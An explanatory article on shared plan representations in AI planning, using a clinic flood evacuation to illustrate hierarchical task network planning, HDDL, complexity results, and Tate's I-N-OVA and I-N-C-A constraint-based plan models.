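# Shared plan representations: how people and machines can agree on what a plan or request means

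## What is a plan representation, and why share one?

A plan representation is a structured description of a plan's activities, their order, and the conditions and limits on them. Planning programs have used such descriptions since the early 1970s. A shared plan representation is one that both people and software can read, with the same fixed meaning for both. The idea comes from knowledge-based planning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which researchers write down what practitioners know about a kind of work so that a program can plan with it. It matters again because companies now offer AI agents that show users a plan before acting on it.

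### The vocabulary of planning

A small clinic has 12 patients, four on stretchers and eight who can walk. Its one ambulance takes two stretchers, and its one bus seats ten. It is 16:30, and forecasters expect a flood at 18:00. The manager types "evacuate the clinic to the school" into a planning program.

The goal is the state the manager wants, with every patient at the school. An action is a step that changes the state of the world, such as driving the ambulance from the clinic to the school. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen (the ambulance is at the clinic, the patients are aboard, the road is open), and effects, which hold afterwards (the ambulance and its two patients are at the school). A plan is a collection of actions, with whatever order and timing they need, that should lead from the situation at 16:30 to the goal. Preconditions and effects connect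 the actions in a plan. For example, the ambulance cannot load its second pair of patients until it has driven back, because only the return trip puts it at the clinic again.

The planner is the program that works out the plan. The executor is whoever or whatever carries it out, here the two drivers and the clinic's nurses, though in other settings it might be a robot or another program. The planner works from a domain model, which describes the available actions, the accepted ways of doing larger tasks, and relevant facts such as how many stretchers fit in the ambulance and which roads lead to the school. The manager's request contains none of this information, so the planner can get it only from the model. If the model lists a road that closed last week, the planner can produce a plan that is correct according to the model but that the driver can't use.

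### Two ways to lose the manager

Suppose the program replies in free text: "Take the stretcher patients by ambulance and the others by bus, and have everyone out before the flood." The manager would probably approve this because it is short and nothing in it looks wrong, but it omits that the ambulance must make two trips, since it holds two stretchers and there are four stretcher patients. "Out before the flood" can also be read in at least two ways. If it means that the ambulance must leave the clinic for the second time by 18:00, then two loadings, two drives and one unloading must fit into the 90 minutes. If it means that the last patient must be inside the school by 18:00, a third drive and a second unloading must fit too. The bus has two spare seats once the eight walking patients are aboard, and the reply doesn't specify whether they are for nurses.

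Current language models can interpret a sentence like this fluently. But the manager, the program and the ambulance driver may each fill the gaps differently while still following the plan, and they can't tell from the text who is right.

Suppose instead that the program keeps its plan as internal data, in a table where one entry says that vehicle 1 moves from node 0 to node 4 at minute 12 if variable r7 equals 1. This plan is no longer vague, so the program can check that no vehicle is over capacity and that every trip ends in time. But the manager can't tell that r7 stands for the low road, which she has seen flood an hour before the rest of the district. She can accept or refuse the whole plan, but she can't correct the one entry she would recognize as wrong if she understood it. If the ambulance gets stuck, she will have to answer for a decision she couldn't examine.

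A shared representation is meant to be as precise as the table and as readable as the sentence. The manager could read the second ambulance trip as an item with its two patients, its road and its deadline, and each of these details would also be a value the program can check and recompute. If she crosses out the low road, the planner works out the consequences.

### Tate's case for intelligible planning

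The fullest argument for this approach comes from Austin Tate, who began planning research at the University of Edinburgh in 1972 and led its Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute (AIAI) for about three decades. In *Intelligible AI Planning* (2000), he wrote that "black box or fully automated solutions are not acceptable in many situations". A black box here is a planner that takes in a problem and returns an answer without letting the people concerned see any of its work. In *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2014), Tate narrowed the claim to situations "where human responsibility is paramount". Under this rule, a program that picks the route for a parcel van could stay a black box, but one that decides which stretcher patients wait for the second trip could not.

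Textbook planning is a search for a sequence of available actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Tate regards this as a small part of the job. People also have to model the domain, work out who can do what, and communicate tasks, plans, intentions and effects to one another. The 2014 paper lists three assumptions that keep most planning research away from such work: an all-knowing agent draws up the entire plan centrally, descriptions of actions capture every condition under which they apply and every effect they have, and nothing changes the world except the actions in the plan. All three are false for the clinic, where the manager and the drivers know different things, no model lists everything that can go wrong with a stretcher, and the water rises whatever anyone does.

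Tate concluded from this that if real planning is, as the 2014 paper puts it, "as much a social activity as a computational task", then the representation of plans matters more than any one algorithm for producing them. Once an algorithm has found a plan, the manager reads it and the driver receives it in that representation, and both can object to it. The representation also allows a team to swap one algorithm for a better one without everybody having to learn a new kind of plan. Tate's own design separates the representation from the algorithms. An outer level holds plans in terms that people can relate to, with standard procedures in chunks of typically five to eight actions. Inside it, search programs and constraint solvers (programs that look for values satisfying a set of conditions) check feasibility and fill in detail.

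Tate explained that his slogan, "search and you're dead", was a warning about unconstrained search, and that every planner his group built contained sophisticated search. He disagreed with enthusiasts who thought solvers had become so good that domain knowledge was unnecessary. Their position has some merit, because a solver can guarantee that a plan meets every condition in the model, which a tired manager can't do by reading the plan. But the guarantee covers only what is in the model, so someone who knows about the low road has to be able to see that the plan uses it.

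Neither paper reports a trial in which people planned better with an intelligible planner than with an opaque one. Their evidence is a comparison with the work of Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how fire commanders, soldiers and others decide under pressure. Klein found that experts mostly recognized a workable course of action and adapted it. They seldom compared options deliberately, though they did deliberate when the situation was new to them. Tate went through Klein's book and matched its findings to techniques from AI planning: taking the first plan that meets the essential criteria, expanding an outline only where needed, and watching for early signs of failure. When Tate asked for comments, Klein saw a "strong kinship" with the project but worried that the formal constraints that help researchers describe these strategies in detail might also prevent them from harnessing the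 strategies' power. The resemblance between planning techniques and expert habits makes it plausible that experts could work with such a planner, but it doesn't show whether they would plan any better with it.

### From NOAH to language-model agents

People and programs were sharing plans well before Tate's paper. *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* (Sacerdoti, 1975), from the Stanford Research Institute, described a family of programs called NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies). Earlier planners had produced a single sequence of actions, but NOAH held a plan at several levels of detail at once and left actions unordered where their order did not matter. It used the same data structure to plan a task and to guide a person through it, in larger or smaller steps depending on their competence.

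The progress report edited by Nilsson (1975), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a project to build a computer consultant for inexperienced mechanics and includes a sample dialogue about assembling a small air compressor. The apprentice wears a headset, hears instructions in a synthetic voice, and can answer OK, HOW? or WHY?, among other things. Asking HOW? gets more detailed instructions. "Install pump" becomes "connect pump to platform", then an instruction to position the pump, and eventually the number and size of the bolts. Asking WHY? gets the purpose of a step. The apprentice needs a screwdriver to tighten a screw, which helps to attach a brace, which is part of installing the brace, which is part of assembling the compressor. If the apprentice asks WHY? again, the program replies "ask the boss" because it has no further reason to give.

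The exchange worked because the question and the answer both referred to places in the same structure. The apprentice could ask about the plan and pause it, but the sharing was limited because none of the permitted replies let the apprentice change it.

Sacerdoti and Tate were both doctoral students in this period, and Tate and Galanos (2024), in an interview on the history of AI at Edinburgh, describe a mutual influence that fed into Tate's planner Nonlin. Tate built it in 1975 and 1976, in a project that joined AI with operations research, the mathematical study of how to organize work. Engineers in that field already had good procedures for scheduling a large job once they had a project network, a chart showing its tasks and which must come before which. But as Tate (1977) pointed out in *Generating Project Networks*, they drew up the chart by intuition. Nonlin was meant to help a human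 user construct it. The program also recorded which action supplied the conditions that another action needed, so a planner could check why an action was in the plan. If the ambulance's return trip is there so that the second pair can be loaded, a planner that cancels the second pair can drop the return trip too.

The Edinburgh group worked on Nonlin's successor, O-Plan, from 1983 to 1999. O-Plan extended planning into execution and repair, and according to AIAI it became the basis for a planner that the European Space Agency used in preparing Ariane rocket payloads. I-X, a set of tools for people and programs working on a task together, followed in 2000, and work on its planning code continued until 2012. Its plan representation consisted of issues, nodes, constraints and annotations. Over four decades, the emphasis moved from giving a person a finished plan in instalments, as NOAH did,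 to treating people and software as contributors who could each change the plan, as I-X did.

These systems had specialist users such as engineers, military planners and rescue coordinators. Language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and uses tools to complete a task, have since brought plans to the general public. Google's Gemini Deep Research drafts a research plan that the user can edit before pressing a start button, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. Coding agents offer something similar. Anthropic's course material describes engineers who revise and approve a written plan before the agent Claude Code makes the changes. These plans are usually lists of sentences. Anyone can read them, whereas plans made with Tate's tools were never accessible to so many people, but they have the same gaps as the manager's free-text plan. For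 example, "update the tests" can mean repairing them or deleting the ones that fail.

### Three readers of one plan

The clinic's difficulty involves the driver as well as the manager and the program. Planning researchers were slow to take this whole chain seriously. Tate (1995) observed that they had developed planners in isolation, with only a simple notion of how anyone would give them tasks or use the results.

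O-Plan's designers had tried to correct this by dividing the work among three agents. *Authority Management* (Tate, 1993) illustrates the scheme with an evacuation from a fictitious island called Pacifica. A task-assignment agent acts for the user and specifies what is to be done, a planning agent works out how to do it, and an execution agent carries out the plan, using a more detailed model of conditions on the ground than the other two have. Each agent keeps its own version of the plan and a list of unresolved issues. The agents communicate by sending "plan patches", which are fragments of plan with any unresolved issues attached and an indication of where each fragment belongs in the receiver's version. Before accepting a patch, the receiver must be able to interpret the fragment, deal with the attached issues and find the fragment's place in its own plan. When the paper was written,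 much of this was still a design, and the existing execution agent could do little more than dispatch actions and report faults.

The scheme shows that a requester, a planner and an executor all handle a plan, and that each can introduce a separate misunderstanding. The manager may approve something other than what the program worked out. The program may have planned for a request she did not intend. Even when those two agree, the driver can misread the plan.

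Tate's remarks on timing illustrate this last risk. The simplest way to fit a fragment into someone else's plan is to give a clock time, since everybody has a clock. But Tate noted that a clock time gives the receiver little information about the intention behind it. Suppose the ambulance driver is told to leave the clinic at 17:20 on the second trip, and at 17:20 only one of the two remaining stretcher patients is aboard. If the manager and the planner meant "leave when both are loaded, and in any case in time to reach the school by 18:00", the driver should wait a few minutes. A driver who knows only the departure time may follow the plan exactly and leave a patient behind.

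## How does hierarchical task network planning work?

In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the user names some work to be done, and the planner breaks it into smaller tasks, using recipes that people have written, until an executor can carry out every task that remains. Each action in the finished plan is linked to the larger task it helps complete. For example, a driver told to "leave at 17:20" could see from the plan what the departure is for. NOAH, Nonlin and O-Plan all built their plans as HTNs and so kept this link.

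### The parts of a task network

Driving the ambulance to the school is a primitive task, which an executor can carry out directly. Evacuating the clinic is a compound task, which has to be broken into smaller tasks first. A method is one permitted way of breaking up a compound task, and a task may have several methods.

Researchers built planners on these ideas for almost twenty years with little formal theory behind them. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, gave exact definitions, with a rich language of constraints. Most recent work uses a leaner version, like the one that Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019) set out in *HDDL*. Leaving out variables, its parts are these:

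- A task network is a triple (T, ≺, α). T is a finite set of identifiers, a ≺ b means that a comes before b, and α gives the name of the task behind each identifier. The identifiers are necessary because one task can occur twice, as when the ambulance makes the same drive again.
- A primitive task is an action with preconditions and effects. Its effects are a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false.
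- A compound task has only a name. What it does to the world depends on the methods the planner picks.
- A method is a pair: a compound task and a task network that may replace it.
- An HTN problem consists of a domain model with all these tasks and methods, an initial state and an initial task network. A goal condition is optional.

A solution is a task network that contains only primitive tasks and that the planner can reach from the initial network by applying methods and perhaps adding ordering constraints. At least one order that the network permits must be executable from the initial state. For example, a plan that leaves "lock the medicine cupboard" and "fetch the insulin" unordered still counts as a solution, although only fetching first will work. Someone reading the plan could wrongly assume that either order works. Some other kinds of planning require every permitted order to work.

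### One decomposition step

Suppose a network (T, ≺, α) contains an identifier t that stands for the compound task c, and a method allows the network (U, ≺ᵤ, β) to replace c. The planner renames identifiers so that T and U have none in common. The new network (T′, ≺′, α′) is then:

```
T′ = (T \ {t}) ∪ U

≺′ = {(a, b) ∈ ≺ : a ≠ t and b ≠ t}
     ∪ ≺ᵤ
     ∪ {(a, b) : a ∈ T, b ∈ U, a ≺ t}
     ∪ {(a, b) : a ∈ U, b ∈ T, t ≺ b}

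α′ = (α \ {(t, c)}) ∪ β
```

The sign ∈ means "belongs to", ∪ joins two sets, \ removes the second set from the first, and a pair (a, b) in an ordering means that a comes before b. The top line replaces t with the method's subtasks. The ordering ≺′ has four parts: the old orderings that don't involve t, the method's own orderings, pairs that place every new subtask after whatever came before t, and pairs that place every new subtask before whatever came after t. The last line updates the names.

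### The clinic, step by step

The planner starts with a network containing one task, the manager's request to "evacuate the clinic to the school". The model has one method for this task, which splits it into three subtasks: move the stretcher patients (s), move the walking patients (w) and secure the medicines (m). The method requires securing the medicines before moving the walking patients (m ≺ w), because the nurse who locks the medicines away leaves on the bus. After this step, the network is {s, w, m} with that single ordering constraint.

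The planner next replaces w with three steps: boarding the bus, driving it to the school and getting off. The third part of the ordering rule then places m before all three steps, so boarding has to wait for the medicines too, though only the departure needs to. If the manager wants only the departure to wait, somebody has to write the method in finer detail.

The model has two methods for moving the stretcher patients. The single-trip method gets the ambulance to the clinic, loads everyone, gets it to the school and unloads everyone. The two-trip method does the same for one pair of patients, then the other. In this example, the planner tries the single trip first. It uses progression, which Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015) describe in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning*. The planner picks a task with no unfinished tasks ordered before it. If the task is compound, the planner uses a method to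 replace it with subtasks. If it is primitive, the planner checks its preconditions, updates the record of the world and removes the task from the network.

The planner immediately removes "Get the ambulance to the clinic" because the ambulance is there and the model has an "already there" method with no subtasks. Loading the first patient leaves one free stretcher place, and loading the second leaves none. Loading the third requires a free place, so this branch fails. Loading is a primitive task with no alternative methods, so the planner backtracks. It returns to the last choice that still has an untried option, the choice of a single trip, and restores the network and the state as they were then, with the ambulance empty.

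The two-trip method contains four "get the ambulance to" tasks: clinic, school, clinic, school. The first disappears as before, and the other three each become a drive. The number of drives follows from the methods and the ambulance's starting location, and isn't written into the model. Because the manager has crossed out the low road, each drive takes 20 minutes by the hill road. The driving takes 60 minutes in total, so if it starts at 16:30, it ends at 17:30.

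That leaves half an hour before the flood, and the loading and unloading must fit into it. The definitions above can't express this check because they have no measure of time. Planners that handle durations need an extended formalism or a separate scheduling program.

### Why a task is not a goal

A classical planner accepts any sequence of actions that ends in the desired state. Given the goal "all twelve patients at the school", it could put two stretchers in the aisle of the bus if its model includes actions for lifting them in and out and no condition forbids it. An HTN planner can do this only if some method allows it, even if the result would satisfy the goal.

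Erol and colleagues use houses to explain the difference between a goal and a task. Buying a house achieves the goal of having one, but it doesn't carry out the task of building one. Some tasks, such as their example of a round trip to New York, have no useful end state. The same is true of a flood drill at the clinic. If the drill goes well, everybody ends up back in bed, where they started, so a planner given only the desired end state can return an empty plan.

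Methods therefore record how people want work done as well as how it can be done. In another of the 1994 examples, an agent without a driving licence needs to get to New York. It could take lessons, pass the test and drive there, but a user who finds this absurd can write the method to allow driving only if the agent already has a licence.

Erol and colleagues proved that the hierarchy adds expressive power, though some researchers at the time saw it only as a way to speed up search. Their proof uses a comparison with grammar. Primitive tasks are like words, compound tasks are like "noun phrase" or "clause", and methods are like the rules that expand them. Goal-based planning can define only sets of plans that correspond to the simplest grammars, called regular. HTN planning can define all of those and more, such as plans that must have one step down for every step up, for any number of steps.

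HTN planning is rigid because the planner depends on the methods it has been given. If the fire service turns up with a truck, a planner without a method for trucks can't use it, and writing enough methods is hard work. Geier and Bercher (2011), in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, studied a compromise in which the planner may insert actions that no method supplied. The planner could then use the truck, if the model had actions for driving and loading it. But it might also put the stretchers in the bus aisle, and the manager could no longer trace every action up to a task she recognized.

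### Total order, partial order and SHOP

The clinic's network is partially ordered because the medicines come before the bus, but the ambulance's work has no fixed place relative to either. The planner can therefore interleave the ambulance's work with the other tasks. A totally ordered network puts all its tasks in one sequence, and each task's subtasks finish before the next task begins. If the bus went first and the drivers followed such a plan exactly, the ambulance would start 20 minutes late and finish at 17:50 at the earliest, leaving ten minutes for all the loading.

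Planning is much easier, though, when tasks are totally ordered. SHOP (Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner), from the late 1990s, plans tasks in the order in which the executor will carry them out, so at every step it has a complete description of the current state and can test elaborate conditions before choosing a method. The methods for a task can be listed in order, in which case SHOP uses the first one whose condition holds.

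Georgievski and Aiello (2015), in *HTN planning*, describe SHOP as efficient even on complex problems, but it needs domain knowledge that somebody has to write with great care and that can come close to being an algorithm. In 2000 the organizers of the International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP because faults in its domain knowledge had led it to produce plans that didn't solve the competition's problems. Researchers then argued over whether giving a planner so much knowledge was cheating. The faults matter more than that argument to a team that shares plans with such a program, because a planner can follow its methods perfectly and still return a wrong plan that looks as orderly as a right one.

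Partial order also means that a method's precondition can stop holding before its subtasks begin. Many planners allow a method to have its own precondition, which they implement as an extra checking step before the method's subtasks. In a totally ordered plan, the check comes immediately before those subtasks, but Höller and colleagues point out that in a partially ordered plan other tasks can come between them. Suppose the method for boarding the bus requires a free porter. If the ambulance crew takes the porter after the check succeeds, the plan still counts as valid unless the boarding action repeats the condition. A manager who reads "if a porter is free" would probably expect the porter to be there when boarding starts.

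### HDDL, a common language for methods

Until recently nearly every HTN planner had its own input language, so a hospital that had modelled its procedures for one planner couldn't simply try another. Höller and colleagues proposed HDDL, the Hierarchical Domain Definition Language, as a common format. It extends PDDL, the standard language for planning without hierarchies. The clinic's two-trip method could look like this, with question marks in front of the variables:

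```
(:method two-trips
  :parameters (?a ?b ?c ?d - patient)
  :task (move-stretcher-patients ?a ?b ?c ?d)
  :ordered-subtasks (and
    (carry-pair ?a ?b)
    (carry-pair ?c ?d)))
```

For a partial order, the author writes `:subtasks` instead, labels each subtask and lists which subtasks must come before others. HDDL also requires authors to declare every compound task. In some older languages, any task not defined as an action counted as compound, so if the author forgot to define "load", the software would accept the model and treat "load" as a compound task with no methods.

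HDDL leaves out SHOP's if-else chains. Höller and colleagues argue that these chains are advice to the planner about where to search first, and that a domain description should contain only the "physics" of the domain. The distinction is useful for human readers too, but HDDL can't fully enforce it. If a method always sends the ambulance before the bus, a reader can't tell from the method whether that order is a medical priority or was chosen to make planning faster.

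The organizers of the 2020 planning competition adopted HDDL for their first hierarchical track. The original language has no way to represent numbers or time, so it can't represent the clinic's 18:00 deadline. *HDDL 2.1* (2023) proposed an extension for durations and other temporal constraints as a starting point for discussion.

### How hard is it to find or check a plan?

Erol and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists. The problem is semi-decidable, which means that a program can be guaranteed to find a plan eventually if there is one, but may run forever if there is none. The result holds even when there are no variables, each method has at most two subtasks, and the subtasks within each method are totally ordered. It does require methods that can lead back to the same compound task, and an initial network with unordered tasks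 whose actions can interleave.

The proof again uses the comparison with grammar. One initial task can generate any string of a first grammar, and another can generate any string of a second. Preconditions force the two to take turns, with the second task repeating each letter that the first has just produced. A plan exists exactly when some string belongs to both grammars, and it was already known that no algorithm can decide this for all pairs of grammars. Goal-based planning without function symbols is decidable because a plan never needs to pass through the same state twice, which leaves only finitely many plans to examine. This limit doesn't apply to HTN planning, since a task may require going through the same state many times.

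In *Symmetries and Other Variations of "End-Recursive" HTN Problems*, Tang and Bercher (2026) studied problems in which every method is empty or contains one primitive and one compound task in a fixed order. They showed that an algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists if the problem starts with a single compound task, but that no algorithm can always do so if it starts with two unordered compound tasks.

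Restrictions on order and recursion make the problem decidable. The table gives the exact complexity classes that Alford and colleagues list for problems without variables. "Totally ordered" here applies to both the initial network and the methods.

| Recursion in the methods | Totally ordered | Partially ordered |
|---|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Only through a method's last subtask | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
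| Unrestricted | EXPTIME-complete | Semi-decidable |

PSPACE problems can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. EXPTIME and EXPSPACE allow exponential time and exponential memory, respectively, and NEXPTIME allows exponential time plus the ability to guess correctly. "Complete" means that a problem is as hard as any in its class. With variables, most of these problems move up by an exponential. These classes describe the worst case, and the clinic is far from it because its model is tiny and no task can lead back to itself, so the search must end.

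Checking a finished plan is a separate problem. It comes up when the manager rearranges steps by hand and the program has to determine whether its methods still allow the result, or when somebody compares an AI agent's recorded actions with such a hierarchy. In goal-based planning the check is quick, because the program only has to run through the actions and see whether they work and reach the goal. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that checking a plan against a hierarchy is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. The problem stays NP-complete for a given sequence of actions even if the actions have no preconditions or effects, the methods impose no order and are not recursive, and the hierarchy is only two levels deep.

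Checking a plan is hard because a list of actions doesn't show which task each action belongs to, so the checker has to find a set of method choices that together account for every action. If every method is totally ordered and the problem starts from a single task, the check takes only polynomial time, because it amounts to parsing a sentence with a grammar.

Behnke and colleagues found that a list of the methods used does not solve the problem for partially ordered plans, because tasks with the same name can be matched up in too many ways. Once the matching is fixed, comparing the two networks is quick. This is a practical reason to pass on a plan with its hierarchy and identifiers intact, along with one order that works, so that the school, the drivers and the program can all check it quickly.

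### How good are current planners?

HyperTensioN won the 2020 competition's hierarchical track using efficient recursive search without a heuristic (an estimate of how much work remains on each branch), though few planners with heuristics took part that year. In 2023, planners built on PANDA, which uses heuristics, won every track for totally ordered problems. In the partially ordered tracks, a system by Wu, Lin and colleagues won two categories by converting each problem into a totally ordered one before planning. This conversion helped even though it can discard plans that depend on interleaving tasks.

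Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked whether language models could write better estimates. They gave each model a domain's HDDL file, its smallest and largest problems and a worked example from another domain. The model then wrote a Python program that estimates how many primitive actions are still needed. The researchers discarded programs that crashed or timed out on the smallest problem and ran the others on 180 problems from seven domains, with a 30-minute limit per problem.

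With the language model and search algorithm fixed in advance for each domain, the planner solved 143 problems. With two standard heuristics, the same planner solved 132 and 130. The 143 is slightly inflated because it counts the best result among the chosen model's programs on each problem. Picking the best model and algorithm after seeing the results raised the total to 155, compared with 153 for PANDA's best configuration. That selection isn't possible in practice, so PANDA remains at least as good a choice.

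The generated heuristics helped most where the cost of a task depends on the state. One of the standard heuristics assumes that the planner will use the lowest-cost method for every pending task, which is often the method for a task that is already done. At the clinic, this heuristic would treat "get the ambulance to the clinic" as needing no actions and miss the return leg. In the Barman domain, the planner typically examined about 2 percent as many search nodes with the generated heuristics as with this standard one. In Towers they hardly helped, because at most one method ever applies and the planner has no choice to make.

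Of the 928 generated programs, only 482 solved at least one problem, and most of the failures came from misusing the planner's programming interface. A bad program could only waste time, because the planner itself still applied the methods, checked the preconditions, and never discarded a branch because of an estimate. The language model therefore could not add an invalid action to a plan.

All seven domains were totally ordered, without numbers or durations. We can therefore learn little from the results about problems like the clinic's, which involves two vehicles working at once and a deadline.

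### Do experts plan this way?

Tate's comparison of hierarchical planners with Klein's experts is based on a note he wrote for a US Army project in June 1999, under the heading "But I Don't Plan, I Just Know What to Do". The note lists 16 features of AI planning and cites pages in Klein's book for 12 of them.

Some of the matches are close. Klein described situations that left an expert with one obvious option, and the preconditions on methods can similarly narrow a planner's choices. Klein also advised including only enough detail to show that a plan is possible, and Tate's approach likewise expands an outline only where necessary. Standard operating procedures, which Tate also matched to the book, closely resemble methods.

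But much of the list has little to do with hierarchy. A planner that worked from goals alone could also settle for the first adequate plan, monitor its execution or repair it when something went wrong. The feature that defines HTN planning, the expansion of an abstract plan into greater detail, is one of the four features for which Tate cited no page. Klein listed it in his reply among things "consistent with what I think needs to be done", but that is an expert's opinion about how a planning system should work, not an observation of how fire commanders think.

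Hierarchical task network planning resembles expert thinking least in how it searches, since Klein's experts seldom deliberated over options. The planner at the clinic had to load two patients in its internal model and fail on the third before it rejected the single trip. An experienced manager would see four stretchers and an ambulance with two places, and immediately think of two trips. The comparison gives a reason to describe plans to experts as tasks and familiar procedures, but almost no reason to think that experts make their own plans by trying a method, failing and backing up.

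## What must a shared plan representation contain?

A task hierarchy shows what each step of the clinic's plan is for, but it has no place for the manager's reason for crossing out the low road or for unanswered questions. Tate wanted a representation that could hold these too, so he treated every part of a plan as a constraint.

### A plan as a set of constraints

Between 16:30 and 18:00 the clinic's staff could do a huge number of different things, and most of them would leave somebody behind. Tate (1996), in *Representing Plans as a Set of Constraints*, described a plan as a set of constraints that together limit what may happen when someone carries it out. If B is the set of all courses of action possible in the domain and C is the set of constraints, his idea looks like this in symbols:

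```
allowed by the plan = { b ∈ B : b satisfies every constraint in C }
```

Adding a constraint to C can shrink this set but never enlarge it. People and programs can therefore build a plan together by sending each other constraints instead of whole plans. For example, the manager sends "no vehicle takes the low road", and the planner sends back the latest time at which the ambulance can leave. In *&lt;I-N-C-A&gt;*, Tate (2003) described people and programs that "mutually constrain" the possibilities, each doing what they are good at. His design puts neither in charge, though a particular system can give one priority.

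An unfinished plan has the same form as a finished one and simply allows more courses of action, which later constraints can narrow down.

A deadline restricts activities already in the plan, but adding a third ambulance trip would introduce new choices, such as when it starts and who drives. Tate therefore gave a special status to constraints of the form "include this activity". They define the space of possible plans, and all other constraints restrict that space.

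A more serious weakness is that *Representing Plans as a Set of Constraints* never defines "constraint". When Tate put the paper up for open review, an anonymous referee objected that, without a definition, practically anything would fit the model, including a program for diagnosing faults. In the review discussion, Tate (1998) welcomed the generality and listed the categories of constraint, but he didn't define the term. He added that the paper wasn't meant as a formal account and that later papers would supply a logical language for part of the model. The referee's objection matters in practice because people who exchange constraints need to know which courses of action each one excludes, and they can't learn that from a list of categories.

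### The parts of I-N-OVA and I-N-C-A

Tate called his first version I-N-OVA, pronounced "innovate". The letters stand for issues, nodes, orderings, variables and auxiliary constraints. The auxiliary group covers such things as authority, conditions and resources, and Tate had added spatial constraints by 2000. The later version, I-N-C-A, collects all the detailed constraints under C and uses A for annotations. In that form, the clinic's plan might look like this:

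| Part | Entries in the clinic's plan |
|---|---|
| Issues | By 18:00, must the last patient be inside the school, or only out of the clinic? |
| Nodes | Secure the medicines. Move the walking patients (board the bus, drive to the school, get off). Move the stretcher patients (carry the first pair, carry the second pair). |
| Constraints | Secure the medicines before anyone boards the bus. Carry the first pair before the second. Put at most two stretchers in the ambulance. Keep all vehicles off the low road. |
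| Annotations | Reason for avoiding the low road: it floods about an hour before the rest of the district (manager, 16:35). |

An issue is a matter still to be settled, and settling it may add activities or constraints to the plan. The Edinburgh group had used other names, including "flaws" and "to-do list entries", before choosing "issues" in 1994 because the word covers opportunities as well as problems. For years they worded issues as actions, which people confused with the activities in the plan, so by 2003 Tate was experimenting with questions instead. For example, "Ask the fire service for a truck" could be a step in the evacuation, while "Could the fire service send a truck?" is clearly something to find out.

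An open question is an odd kind of constraint, since it doesn't exclude anything until someone answers it. Tate used the term "implied constraints" for the restrictions that would follow. Keeping the questions in the plan lets a different program, or a manager who comes on shift at 17:00, take over a half-finished plan and see what is still open. If a planning program keeps its list of unfinished work only in its own memory, the list doesn't move with the plan, which could then easily pass for a finished one.

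The nodes are activities, each of which can contain smaller activities, as in HTN planning. The constraints define how the activities may relate to one another, to time and to the available resources.

Annotations record information for people, especially the reasons for decisions. Tate expected them to help when a plan has to change. Suppose forecasters now expect the flood later, at 22:00. Anyone who reads the annotation can work out that the low road should be passable until about 21:00, and can lift the restriction until then. If the plan contained only "keep all vehicles off the low road", the driver couldn't tell whether the problem was water or a collapsed bridge.

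In some applications that Tate's group built, people raised and answered issues and decided which activities to add, while programs kept the detailed constraints consistent. Both wrote annotations. This division of work suits the clinic, where the manager knows about the road and the program is better at adding up journey times.

### Handling issues and respecting constraints

I-Plan, the planner in the I-X tools, alternates between two cycles, which Tate summed up as "handle issues, respect constraints". Suppose loading or unloading a pair of stretchers takes five minutes, on top of the 20 minutes for each drive.

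In the issue cycle, the planner picks an open issue and a way of handling it. It might pick the question about 18:00 and handle it by asking the manager. If she answers that the last patient must be inside the school, the planner removes the issue and adds the constraint that the second pair must be unloaded by 18:00.

In the constraint cycle, separate components called constraint managers check the new constraint against the others and work out what follows from it. As Tate describes it, they add these consequences to the plan and report any violations. The final unloading must start by 17:55, so the ambulance must leave the clinic with the second pair by 17:35. The driver can now see both the departure time and the deadline that requires it.

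If each loading and unloading took ten minutes, the ambulance couldn't finish before 18:10. The constraint managers would report the conflict, and the planner would have a new issue to handle, such as whether another vehicle could take the second pair. Resolving that issue might add an activity to the plan, whereas the question about 18:00 could only restrict activities already in it. Tate compared this to the difference between planning, which can introduce new actions, and scheduling, which arranges existing ones.

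Constraint managers can also answer "maybe". Suppose that loading the first pair and boarding the bus each need a porter. The component that keeps track of staff can accept this if at least one of three conditions holds:

```
loading the first pair ends before boarding the bus begins
or boarding the bus ends before loading the first pair begins
or the two activities use different porters
```

The planner can then look for the condition that causes the least trouble, or the manager can choose one. All three conditions are about order or identity, so the components that handle time and variables can check them without any other information about staffing. Orderings and variables have their own letters in I-N-OVA because other constraints often have to refer to them. Tate called constraints with this linking role "critical" and let them vary by application, since a program for designing physical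 objects might need spatial constraints in the same role.

### What other designs include and leave out

PDDL, the language that HDDL extends, has a much narrower purpose. Researchers created it to exchange test problems (Tate, 1998, *Roots of SPAR*). A PDDL model describes the available actions, the starting situation and the goal. The planner then outputs the plan, usually just a list of actions, with times if the model includes them. PDDL therefore gives two programs the same problem, but it has no place to record the manager's reason or the open question about 18:00.

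The Process Specification Language (PSL) began at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as a way for manufacturing software to exchange process descriptions, and later became the international standard ISO 18629. Its core vocabulary covers activities, their occurrences, points in time and objects, and logical axioms fix what these terms mean. PSL therefore has the formal definitions that the referee found missing from I-N-OVA. For example, it distinguishes "loading a pair of stretchers" as a kind of activity from the particular loading that happens at 16:30. Its designers concentrated on describing processes, not on recording the discussion that leads people to choose one.

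*A Common Knowledge Representation for Plan Generation and Reactive Execution* (Wilkins and Myers, 1995) presented the ACT formalism as a common language for programs that make plans and programs that carry them out. An ACT describes a procedure, including a cue for when to consider it, preconditions, resources, time constraints and a graph of actions, which may include branches, loops and parallel steps. Some of its instructions are especially useful during execution, such as "Require-Until", which keeps a condition in force until some event occurs. ACT has room for comments but no separate place for open issues.

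Even with a common format, the planner and the executor treated parts of an ACT differently. For "Wait-Until", the planner placed a step after some action that would bring about the required condition, while the executor paused until the condition held. The executor also ignored the slot for time constraints, although its developers could have extended it to use them. If the clinic's deadline had been in that slot, it would have reached the executor but not changed what the executor did.

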